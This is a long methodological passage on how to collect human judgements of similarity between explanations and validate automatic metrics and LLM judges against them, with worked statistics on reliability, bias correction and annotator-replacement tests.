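A rating scale lets a judge read one pair at a time, and the ratings put all the pairs in order. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these advantages in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, a competition on comparing stories, but decided against a scale because it is hard to define points that everyone uses the same way. A scale with few points misses fine differences, and people use a longer one inconsistently. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) add that people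 tend to favour one part of a scale, so a 3 from a cautious judge may mean the same as a 5 from a generous one.

A yes-or-no verdict answers the question most researchers care about, such as whether two explanations name the same cause, but it forces judges to pick a side in borderline cases. Explanation F of the cold spoon names both faster heat flow and a colder spoon, so a judge could reasonably say that it shares explanation A's cause or that it doesn't. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe an alternative in which judges select every answer they find reasonable. A judge could then select both "yes" and "no" for A and F, recording an ambiguity that a single verdict would hide.

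In the odd-one-out task, a judge sees three explanations and picks the one least like the other two. Given A, B and D, a judge asked about the cause should pick D, because A and B both name heat flow. Two judges who would use a rating scale differently can still agree on D.

Best-worst scaling is another relative method. Abdalla and colleagues showed people four pairs of sentences at a time and asked which pair was the most closely related and which the least. If a judge sees pairs p, q, r and s and picks p as most related and s as least, that answer gives five of the six possible comparisons, all except q against r. A pair's score is the share of times people picked it as most related minus the share of times they picked it as least related.

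The researchers collected about 22,000 such answers for 5,500 sentence pairs. They split the answers at random into two halves, calculated scores from each half and compared the two rankings. The average correlation between the rankings, called split-half reliability, was 0.84. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used the same method for sentences in African and Asian languages and reported reliabilities from 0.64 to 0.96.

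*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods. Best-worst choices had a reliability of 0.98 and ratings had 0.95, and the choices needed only about 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. However, people were judging how positive terms were, which is much easier than comparing explanations.

### What a relative judgement leaves out

Relative judgements put explanations in order but don't show how similar any two of them are. Explanation E is A with an extra remark, so A, B and E all name the same cause, but a judge still has to pick one as the odd one out, just as they would if all three named different causes. Odd-one-out choices alone therefore can't show how often two models give the same explanation. A researcher would also need yes-or-no verdicts on some of the pairs.

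An earlier version of IDEAlign, the method that Nam and colleagues developed, turns the choices into a score for each pair:

sim(X, Y) = triplets where the judge picked neither X nor Y / all triplets containing both.

If X and Y appear together in 12 triplets and the judge picks the third explanation as the odd one out in 9 of them, their score is 0.75. Random picking would give about 0.33. The score also depends on the third explanations, so X and Y can name different causes and still score close to 1 if every third explanation differs from them more than they differ from each other.

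The number of triplets also grows quickly. Fifteen explanations form 105 pairs but 455 triplets. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes a cognitive science project in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices among 1,854 concepts. Those choices covered less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so the researchers fitted a space of similarities to them. Nam and colleagues resampled their data and estimated that far fewer choices gave a stable ranking, about 300 for one of their tasks and about 600 for the other.

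### How IDEAlign collected expert choices

Nam and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of writing by teachers. For the first, 11 mathematics teachers read transcripts of four middle-school lessons and wrote notes on what the students seemed to understand. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote two sets of notes per lesson. For the second, 32 English teachers and four language models commented on 18 student essays. The texts averaged about 140 words in both tasks.

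The researchers developed the criteria with two experts in mathematics teaching and four in English teaching, and revised the instructions after trying them on a few samples. Judges had to pick the note that differed most in its underlying ideas, or the essay feedback that differed most in the changes the student was asked to make. They had to disregard tone, style and length in both tasks. Ten mathematics educators then made 640 choices about the notes, and seven English teachers made 458 choices about the feedback.

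The study compared these choices with 36 automatic measures, including BLEU, 16 encoders with and without post-processing, topic models and LLM judges. An LLM judge can pick the odd one out directly, but most of the other measures only give a similarity s for each pair. Nam and colleagues converted these into probabilities. For explanations x, y and z, the probability that x is the odd one out is

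P(x) = 1 − [s(x, y) + s(x, z)] / [s(x, y) + s(x, z) + s(y, z)].

This simplifies to s(y, z) divided by the sum of all three similarities, so x is likely to be the odd one out when y and z are alike. For example, spoon explanation C is explanation A with "faster" changed to "slower". Jaccard overlap is 0.90 between A and C, and about 0.105 between explanation B and each of them. B's probability of being the odd one out is therefore 0.90/1.11, or 0.81, and A and C get 0.095 each, but a person asked about the cause would pick C.

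The researchers then measured how far each set of probabilities was from the experts' choices, using the Hellinger distance. If pᵢ is the share of experts who picked item i and qᵢ is the probability that the measure gives it,

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

H is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. If every expert picks C, only C contributes to the sum. Word overlap then has a distance of √(1 − √0.095), or 0.83. Guessing, which gives each item a probability of 1/3, has a distance of √(1 − √(1/3)), or 0.65. Word overlap does worse than guessing here because it gives the wrong item a high probability.

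### Results for the automatic measures

| Measure (average distance, lower is better) | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Embeddings (GPT2-XL) | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1, scoring pairs | 0.624 | 0.452 |
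| GPT-4.1, picking the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 did best on both tasks when it picked the odd one out. Without post-processing, all 16 encoders scored between 0.650 and 0.653 on the reasoning notes, about the same as guessing.

But the conversion formula makes embeddings look worse than they are. Cosines tend to be close together, so the formula turns them into nearly equal probabilities. Suppose the three cosines are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the most similar pair is the right one. The experts' choice gets a probability of only 0.90/2.55, or 0.35. An encoder that ranked every triplet correctly with cosines like these would have an average distance of 0.64, barely better than guessing. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) avoids this problem in a study of images by picking whichever item is outside the most similar pair,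 however small the margin.

The earlier version of the study is more informative because it compared how the measures and the experts ranked pairs. On the essay feedback, the encoders' rank correlations with the experts ranged from 0.195 to 0.563, with the best not far behind GPT-4.1's 0.618. On the reasoning notes, no encoder exceeded 0.133 without post-processing, while BLEU reached 0.360 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.683. So the embeddings contained useful information about the feedback that is mostly hidden in the distances, but they did fail on the notes.

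GPT-4.1's lead on the feedback also depends on its settings. Its distance rose from 0.374 to 0.444 when the researchers made its output more random, and to 0.455 when they told it about the essay assignment, even though the experts had said such background information helped them. Both distances are close to BLEU's 0.449. On the reasoning notes, neither change made much difference.

Asking the model to pick the odd one out worked better than asking it to score pairs. The earlier version tested four models on both tasks with three kinds of prompt (yes or no, a score from 0 to 1, and odd one out), and the odd-one-out prompt did best in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Some of this advantage may come from giving the model the same task as the experts.

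The experts also rated how hard each triplet was. GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority choice on over 70% of the easy reasoning triplets. For the hard ones, the paper reports two different figures, 44.1% and 35.0%, where guessing would give about 33%. Nam and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can help decide what people should look at first but can't replace them. When the experts' own choices were resampled, the rankings correlated at 0.906 for feedback and 0.812 for reasoning, well above GPT-4.1's correlations. These figures are a generous upper limit because they compare the experts' data with samples of the same data, not with new experts' choices.

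### Rewriting notes in a formal style

Nam and colleagues noticed that the encoders and the experts often picked different notes as the odd one out, and suspected that the encoders were influenced by how formal the writing was. To test this, they took the two reasoning notes with the lowest average similarity scores and rewrote them more formally, trying to keep the content the same. They turned one note, which began "Student debate over 10 raised to 2", into a full sentence about whether students should interpret 10 to the power of 2 as 10 × 2 or 10 × 10.

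Similarity rose by 17% with Sentence-BERT, by 82% with a MiniLM encoder, and by amounts in between with the other three encoders tested. GPT-4.1's similarity score rose by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 2%.

This suggests that style alone can make embeddings more similar, but two notes are very little evidence. The rewriting also changed more than formality. Both new versions begin "Students are debating", which only one of the originals did, and one dropped a remark about exponents. The percentages are also a poor basis for ranking the encoders, because they depend on the starting score. A rise of 0.1 is 50% if the original similarity was 0.2, but 12.5% if it was 0.8.

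### Who should judge, and what they should see

Judges need to know enough about the subject to recognise the ideas. Someone who has never learned how heat moves might see little difference between A and D. For *StoryAnalogy* (2023), crowd workers rated two kinds of similarity between stories, and experts rated 200 of the same items. The two groups' ratings correlated at about 0.65 and 0.70, so crowd workers were a usable but imperfect substitute for experts. The gap would probably be larger for specialist explanations. All but one of the teachers who judged for Nam and colleagues had at least eight years' experience.

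Judges should not know who wrote each explanation, because they may expect models to sound alike. The teachers saw anonymous texts by people and models mixed together. Even without names, judges may recognise a writer's style. Reviewers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) also worked blind, and had to give a written reason with each score. These reasons let a researcher check whether a reviewer was judging the idea or its presentation.

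Judges also shouldn't see a metric's result before giving their own judgment. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), two annotators reviewed the groups Claude Opus 5.5 had made by matching points from pairs of explanations, and approved or corrected them. A person may accept a plausible group that they would not have formed themselves, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

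The order of the options matters too. Hatzel and colleagues asked annotators which of two stories was closer to a third, and showed everyone the options in the same order. Annotators picked the first option about 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues randomised which language came first in each pair of reasoning traces, so that a preference for the first option would not consistently favour one language. Randomising the order separately for each judge would also keep that preference from favouring particular texts.

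### Choosing which explanations to compare

Texts picked at random usually have little in common, so researchers usually look for similar ones first. Hatzel and colleagues did this with an encoder trained on stories. They subtracted some of the similarity score from a general-purpose encoder so that shared names and settings would count for less. They then kept only the triplets for which two language models gave different answers, so that people would spend their time on difficult cases.

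Testing a metric on items it was used to select is unfair. The story encoder got 63.25% of the triplets right, while the general encoder it was built from got 66.75%. Hatzel and colleagues attribute the lower score to their selection method, which always included the story that their encoder ranked closest.

Wording and meaning also need to vary separately. Abdalla and colleagues chose sentence pairs with different amounts of word overlap and included 300 pairs with the same meaning but different levels of formality. Even so, people's scores correlated with word overlap at 0.57, so a metric that only counted shared words would look fairly good on this dataset.

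For odd-one-out tasks, a researcher can include triplets in which wording and meaning point to different answers. With A, B and C, the odd one out is C by cause and B by wording. If the triplet is A, D and a copy of A with "quicker" in place of "faster", D is the odd one out by both cause and wording, so a correct choice doesn't show which one a metric followed. Frias's balanced design applied the same idea to pairs. Researchers should report results for the two kinds of triplet separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on the first kind.

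### What disagreement among judges means

People often disagree about similarity even with careful instructions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three of their eight annotators rate each of 90 pairs of chatbot responses from 1 to 5. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.606 for similarity of form, such as layout and sentence structure, but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Hatzel and colleagues report an alpha of 0.33 for their stories, though they deliberately chose hard cases.

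Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three reasons judges disagree. Judges may interpret the task differently, have to pick one of several answers they find reasonable, or make careless mistakes, which are the only one of the three that is clearly an error.

Repeating some items helps to separate carelessness from the other two causes of disagreement. Qiu and colleagues showed each annotator three pairs a second time with the order reversed. In 19 of 24 cases, the annotator gave the same rating for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. Annotators were fairly consistent with themselves, which suggests that much of the disagreement between them came from different standards. For example, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles an annotator who gave paraphrased questions high scores if they had the same topic and aim, even if their conditions differed slightly.

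Averaging over more judges makes scores more reliable. If two judges' ratings correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k judges as kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, r was 0.445 for meaning, so the average of three judges has a reliability of about 0.71. Reaching 0.9 would take about 11 judges. But if the judges apply different criteria, the average mixes those criteria, and a clearer instruction would help more than extra judges.

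Judges can also agree on a choice without agreeing on the reason, so a shared choice is weak evidence that they used the same criterion. In the story task, two annotators made the same choice for 831 of 1,237 triplets. They also ticked which aspects had influenced their decision, and agreement on these aspects was low, with an alpha of only 0.05 to 0.11. This is partly because they ticked "abstract theme" nearly every time, which leaves little variation to agree on.

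People are particularly likely to disagree when all the texts come from different models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) had two people judge each of 100 story triplets, and they agreed on 86%. Agreement fell to 76% when the three stories came from three different models, with 50% expected by chance. A study of inter-model agreement needs comparisons of this kind, but only 25 of the triplets qualified.

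The IDEAlign data are limited evidence of how much experts disagree. On the reasoning notes, guessing scored exactly 0.650, the distance it gets when all the recorded choices for each triplet are the same item. The most likely reason is that only one expert judged each triplet. On the feedback, guessing scored 0.493, so experts must have split on many triplets.

### Are people swayed by style too?

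If people also judge by style, their choices may be a poor standard for measuring shared ideas. A metric that is influenced by style would match those choices more often, and so appear better at detecting shared ideas than it is.

Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that form biases people's judgments of similarity. Their annotators first rated each pair's overall similarity, then rated meaning and form separately a day later. Overall ratings correlated more strongly with meaning (0.714, controlling for form) than with form (0.326, controlling for meaning).

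They also edited three pairs of responses that differed in content so that both responses in each pair had headings, bullet points and similar opening and closing phrases. All eight annotators rated the edited pairs. The table compares these pairs with ordinary pairs whose embeddings were among the least similar.

| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.72 |
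| Edited pair 1 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Edited pair 2 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 4.13 |
| Edited pair 3 | 2.63 | 2.50 | 3.63 |

People rated the edited pairs lower for meaning than the ordinary ones, but rated none of them lower overall. Matching form seems to have made up for the difference in content in the overall ratings, but it did not raise the ratings for meaning. Three pairs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they support asking people about ideas separately instead of asking for a general impression. Asking about form as well may help, because it lets people record separately that two texts look alike.

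*Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (2023) uses separate ratings for how similar two stories are in their events, emotions and morals. For explanations, the equivalent would be to rate the similarity of the cause, the evidence and the conclusion separately.

Nam and colleagues told their judges to disregard style but did not test whether the judges did so. They gave the formally rewritten notes only to encoders and language models, not to teachers. One group of teachers could judge triplets with the original notes, and another group could judge the same triplets with the rewritten notes. Comparing the two groups' choices would show how much style affects people's judgments.

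## Testing a metric against human judgement

Once people have compared the meanings of a set of explanations, researchers can check whether a metric's scores agree with those judgements. Shared wording, topic, length or style should not be enough to explain the agreement, and it should hold for questions and models that the metric's developers did not use. If a study uses a cut-off score to label explanations "same" or "different", it should justify that cut-off.

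### Do the scores follow judgements of meaning?

Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses separately for meaning and form. They also scored the pairs with 25 automatic measures, ranging from embeddings and BLEU to response length and the use of bullet points. One measure, InfoMatch, works like BERTScore but compares sentences instead of tokens. For each sentence, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any sentence in the other response. It then averages these values for each response and combines the two averages into an F-measure.

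Suppose one response has two sentences, whose best matches in the other response score 0.9 and 0.7. The other response contains those two matches and a third sentence whose best match scores only 0.2. The averages are then 0.8 for the first response and 0.6 for the second, and InfoMatch is about 0.69. If each text is a single sentence, InfoMatch equals their cosine, so it doesn't help separate explanation A of the cold spoon from C, which reverses one word.

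The table gives some of the rank correlations with people's ratings. The researchers added StyleDistance, an encoder trained to represent writing style, for reference. The punctuation measure compares how often each response uses commas, dashes, colons and other punctuation.

| Measure | Correlation with meaning | 95% interval | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMatch | 0.606 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.263 |
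| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.325 |
| Punctuation | 0.485 | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.309 |
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.417 | 0.22 to 0.59 | 0.140 |
| StyleDistance | 0.415 | 0.24 to 0.57 | 0.509 |
| Whether both use lists | 0.161 | −0.05 to 0.37 | 0.590 |

InfoMatch tracked the ratings of meaning most closely. It uses the same encoder as the whole-response embedding, so the sentence matching probably made the difference. But all of these figures call for caution, because punctuation tracked the ratings of meaning at least as well as embeddings did, even though commas and dashes don't express ideas. This may be because responses of the same kind tend to share both content and punctuation.

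The ratings also have limits. In one pair of responses explaining what a "linear graph" is in mathematics, one says that the two end points each have one connection, and the other says that every point has two, which describes a closed loop. The pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, and three annotators rated its similarity in meaning 4, 3 and 2 out of 5. The rating instructions covered main points, recommendations and information in general, so a high rating doesn't mean that two responses agree on the central claim. Someone studying whether explanations name the same cause would need annotators to rate that specifically.

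### How much 90 pairs can show

The correlation between embeddings and people's ratings of overall similarity was 0.40. To find its uncertainty, one converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. Here z is 0.424 and the standard error is 1/√87, or 0.107. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.213 and 0.634, which convert back to correlations of 0.21 and 0.56. Qiu and colleagues obtained the same interval by resampling the pairs. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 270 pairs.

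Even this interval may be too narrow, because the 90 pairs came from a pool with only 50 prompts, so many of them share a prompt and are not fully independent. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs would account for this dependence.

The overlap between the intervals for InfoMatch and embeddings is a poor basis for comparing the two metrics, because both correlations use the same pairs and ratings, so an odd rating affects both. A better method is to draw 90 pairs at random with replacement, calculate both correlations on them and record the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval for the advantage of one metric over the other.

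Qiu and colleagues report no such comparison between metrics, but their figures allow a rough one. InfoMatch's correlation with human judgement is 0.189 higher than that of embeddings, and the two metrics had a correlation of 0.646 with each other on a larger set of 500 pairs. A standard approximation for correlations that share a variable then gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.34 for the difference. Treating the two correlations as independent would give −0.03 to 0.40, which includes zero. InfoMatch probably follows meaning better than embeddings here, although picking the best of 25 measures on the same data exaggerates the winner's performance. Its lead of 0.068 over BLEU is probably too small to confirm with 90 pairs.

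Disagreement among the raters also limits how high the correlation can be. The average of three ratings of meaning had an estimated reliability of 0.71, so even a perfect metric would be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.71, or 0.84. Dividing each metric's correlation by that maximum gives 0.72 for InfoMatch and 0.50 for embeddings.

### Ruling out wording, topic, length and style

One simple check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely a metric x follows human ratings y among pairs with the same value of some other feature z:

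r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √{[1 − r(x, z)²][1 − r(y, z)²]}.

Across the same 500 pairs, the ratings of meaning correlate at 0.417 with embedding similarity and 0.538 with BLEU, and the two metrics correlate at 0.633 with each other. With BLEU held fixed, the partial correlation between embedding similarity and meaning is only 0.12, with an interval of about −0.09 to 0.32. With embedding similarity held fixed, BLEU's correlation with meaning is 0.39. On these pairs, then, embeddings added little to what BLEU already showed by counting shared word sequences. Embeddings may still respond to more than wording, since people who make the same point often use the same words, and this calculation attributes all of that overlap to BLEU.

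Li and colleagues argue that a correlation with human labels is never enough by itself. Their example is a toxicity classifier that agrees with people because both wrongly flag African American English as toxic. They propose a three-phase Construct Validity Protocol for measures built on embeddings.

In the first phase, the researcher defines the concept, lists the nuisance factors and collects examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. For shared causes, spoon explanations A and B would be a high example and A and D a low one. A and F would be borderline, since F names both A's cause and D's. Experts then look at the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring cases and judge which cues seem to drive the scores. The second phase is to design the measure so that nuisance factors have less influence, for instance by masking names. The third phase is a set of tests, which the researcher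 reports on five "validity cards":

- **Stability:** whether scores stay about the same after reasonable changes, such as a similar encoder or a reworded prompt.
- **Convergent validity:** whether scores agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings.
- **Discriminant and incremental validity:** whether scores differ from the nuisance factors and add something to them.
- **Known groups:** whether scores separate the high examples from the low ones.
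- **Prediction:** whether scores relate to later outcomes as theory says they should.

The third card matters most for comparing explanations, and it takes two regressions. The first predicts the metric's score from the nuisance factors Zₖ, which for a pair of explanations might be word overlap, difference in length, topic and formatting:

score = α + Σ γₖZₖ + error.

If this predicts the score well, the metric may be little more than a mixture of those factors. The second regression predicts the human rating from the score and the nuisance factors together:

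rating = α + β × score + Σ δₖZₖ + error.

Here β should be clearly above zero, and adding the score should improve predictions for pairs not used to fit the regression.

Li and colleagues tried the first and third cards on a score for whether a short comment expresses gratitude. Features based on word counts explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained only about 2%. Adding the score to these features raised the AUROC for predicting human labels from 0.966 to 0.983. Li and colleagues describe the score as largely recoverable from nuisance factors. That seems harsh, because grateful comments usually contain a word like "thanks", so any good score for gratitude would be predictable from word counts. The same difficulty arises with explanations, since "conducts" is part of the topic of the spoon question but is also the word many people use to state the cause.

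Regression can adjust only for factors the researcher measured, and it works badly if wording and meaning nearly always vary together. Constructing pairs in which wording and meaning vary independently, as in Frias's reversal audit, avoids this.

Few studies do this testing. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed automatic measures of social concepts. Eleven gave strong evidence of reliability, but only one gave strong evidence of convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity. The reviewers did not report how well independent coders would agree on these grades.

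### When metrics give opposite answers

Qiu and colleagues then applied their measures to 18 models. Fifteen were open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families, with one model per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The others were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. They took 300 open-ended questions from Jiang and colleagues' collection, removed any instructions about style or format, and kept the 279 for which every model gave at least 30 usable responses.

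For each measure they calculated three average distances: between one model's responses to the same question (D_intra), between two models' responses to the same question (D_inter), and between random responses from the whole collection (D_random). They combined them as

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

N is 1 if two models' responses differ no more than two responses from the same model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random responses.

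| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| InfoMatch | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of a stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words", and the pattern was much the same for all six types of question. However, the random responses mostly answer different questions, so staying on topic raises N. Suppose two responses with different ideas about the same question have an average embedding distance of 0.20 (an invented figure). Using that in place of D_random would lower N for embeddings from 0.905 to (0.20 − 0.176)/(0.20 − 0.101), or 0.24. A shared question probably increases embedding similarity much more than it increases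 shared word sequences, so the baseline could explain some of the contrast between meaning and wording. The researchers treat N only as a way to rank the measures.

The choice of metric can determine whether models appear to be converging or diverging in meaning. From 2024 to 2026, the distance between different models fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% with InfoMatch, 1.2% with BLEU and 3.2% with ROUGE-L. Models did become more repetitive, as the distance between one model's own responses changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those.

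InfoMatch's higher correlation with human ratings is only a weak reason to trust its result. The change in InfoMatch could partly reflect length, because differences in response length between models grew by 31.5% over the same period, and extra sentences with no counterpart lower the score. The measures do sometimes agree. When Qiu and colleagues compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training, all four measures of content showed the models growing more alike once training began to reward preferred responses.

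### Testing on new material

In that study, people rated response pairs from an existing collection, while the 18 models wrote new responses. Using the metric on the new responses assumes that its scores relate to meaning in the same way as they did for the rated pairs. That assumption often fails, as it did for Frias's repairs to cosine similarity and for Tacheny's calibrated scores.

Researchers should split the material into development and test sets by question before they choose a metric or adjust a prompt. If they split it by pair, explanations of the same question will end up in both sets, and a metric tuned to that question will look better than it is. Holding out a whole family of models for testing is also useful, because a metric may depend on one family's style.

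Several pairs from one question provide less information than the same number from different questions. If each question supplies m pairs and errors within a question have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 60 questions, ten pairs per question and ρ = 0.3, the 600 pairs provide only about as much information as 162 independent pairs. Adding questions is therefore usually better than adding pairs per question.

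### From a correlation to a rate of agreement

A high correlation with human judgement doesn't show how often models agree. Suppose a metric gives five pairs of explanations scores of 0.81, 0.83, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89, and people rank the pairs in the same order. The rank correlation is 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, all five pairs count as matches, even if people think only the last two share an idea. Adding 0.05 to every score wouldn't change the correlation, but it could greatly change the number of pairs above a cut-off.

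The sample can also mislead. Qiu and colleagues spread their 90 pairs across the range of embedding similarity, dropped the extreme 5% at each end and edited some of the responses. This is sensible for estimating a correlation, but the share of similar pairs in such a sample can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary use.

The table shows the results of different cut-offs for an invented metric. The second and third columns come from a labelled set of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs. The last two give the share of pairs in two other collections that would pass each cut-off.

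| Cut-off | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs accepted | Measured rate if 65% truly match | Measured rate if 20% truly match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 40% | 76% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 15% | 57% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 3% | 34% | 12% |

A cut-off of 0.8 has the best balanced accuracy, but it underestimates agreement in one collection and overestimates it in the other. Missed matches and false matches cancel out only at one particular true rate of agreement, so the cut-off that best classifies individual pairs can still give the wrong overall rate.

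Researchers should choose the metric's cut-off on one set of questions, based on whether false matches or missed matches are worse, and then measure the rates of both errors on another set. Using the same pairs for both steps makes the metric look more accurate than it is. They also need enough non-matching pairs to estimate the rate of false matches precisely. If a metric wrongly accepts 5 out of 50 non-matching pairs, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 21%.

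### Correcting the rate with a labelled sample

Instead of looking for a metric without errors, one can estimate the error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of machine predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no judges:

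corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

Here p̂ is the share of unlabelled pairs that the judge accepts, and m is the number of labelled pairs. For labelled pair j, Ŷⱼ is the judge's verdict and Yⱼ is the human verdict. Each is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an LLM judge marks 80% of 5,000 pairs of explanations as agreeing. In a random sample of 100 other pairs from the same study, the judge marks 78 as agreeing and people mark 65. The judge's rate is 13 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 pairs is 80 − 13 = 67%.

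The correction removes the bias, but the uncertainty depends mostly on the labelled pairs. If the judge accepted 62 of the 65 real matches and 16 of the 35 other pairs, the variance formula in the same paper gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 75%. The 100 human labels alone would give 56% to 74%, so the 5,000 judged pairs narrow the interval only slightly. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that each additional judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. Here, even a million more would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error on 100 pairs.

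A poor judge can make the interval wider than the human labels alone would. This would happen here if the judge were wrong on a quarter of the pairs, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. *PPI++* (2023) addresses the problem by choosing a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the judge's contribution:

corrected rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on the sample).

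With λ = 1 this is the estimate of 67%, and with λ = 0 it is simply the human figure of 65%.

Another correction uses the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of real matches it accepts) and specificity q₀ (the share of non-matches it rejects), which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating from labelled examples. If the true rate is θ, the judge should accept a share p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) of the pairs. Solving for θ gives

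θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

In the example, q₁ is 62/65 and q₀ is 19/35, so the estimate is 69%. The two methods give different estimates because the judge accepts 80% of the unlabelled pairs but only 78% of the labelled ones. The first method treats this as a two-point difference in real agreement, while the second treats it as about four points, because this judge accepts so many non-matches that its acceptance rate changes only half as much as the true agreement rate.

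Prediction-powered inference needs labelled pairs that are a random sample of the study's pairs. The second method also works if the researcher has added non-matching pairs, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in labelled and unlabelled pairs. That assumption fails if the added pairs are unusually hard. Researchers comparing groups of models should estimate the error separately for each group, because judges may favour models that resemble them.

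Neither method corrects errors in the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that these errors carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. If raters miss a reversed word and accept A and C as a match, the corrected figure will include the same mistake.

### When a model can replace a human rater

Researchers who want an LLM judge to do the labelling have to decide how good its labels must be. People disagree with one another, so requiring perfect agreement is unreasonable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

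The researcher first sets aside one annotator and measures, for each item, how well the model's label and the excluded annotator's label each agree with the remaining annotators' labels. The test then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model "wins" against that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

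Suppose the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12 of 100 pairs, the excluded annotator does on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the model scores 0.82 and the person 0.88. Calderon and colleagues set the margin, ε, at 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model wins this comparison at a margin of 0.2 even though it did slightly worse, but not at 0.1, because a gap of 0.06 measured on 100 pairs is too close to that limit. A model that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute at the stated margin, but may still be less accurate than a person.

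In experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. But results depended on the exact question. When rating images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Similarly, a model may pass when judging whether two explanations share a conclusion but fail when judging whether they share a cause.

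The basic test is also weak when nearly all pairs match. Suppose three people agree that 95 of 100 pairs are the same and 5 are different. A program that always answers "same" ties with every annotator on 95 pairs and loses on 5. It never detects a difference, but it trails by 0.05 and so passes with either margin. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone studying agreement between models will probably need.

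*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that does not need the same annotators to label every item. The new test repeatedly resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the results rule out, at the 5% level, an increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) of more than 10%. If human alpha is 0.33, for example, a 10% increase in disagreement would lower it to about 0.26. The program that always answers "same" would fail, because replacing one of three human labels with its answer would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

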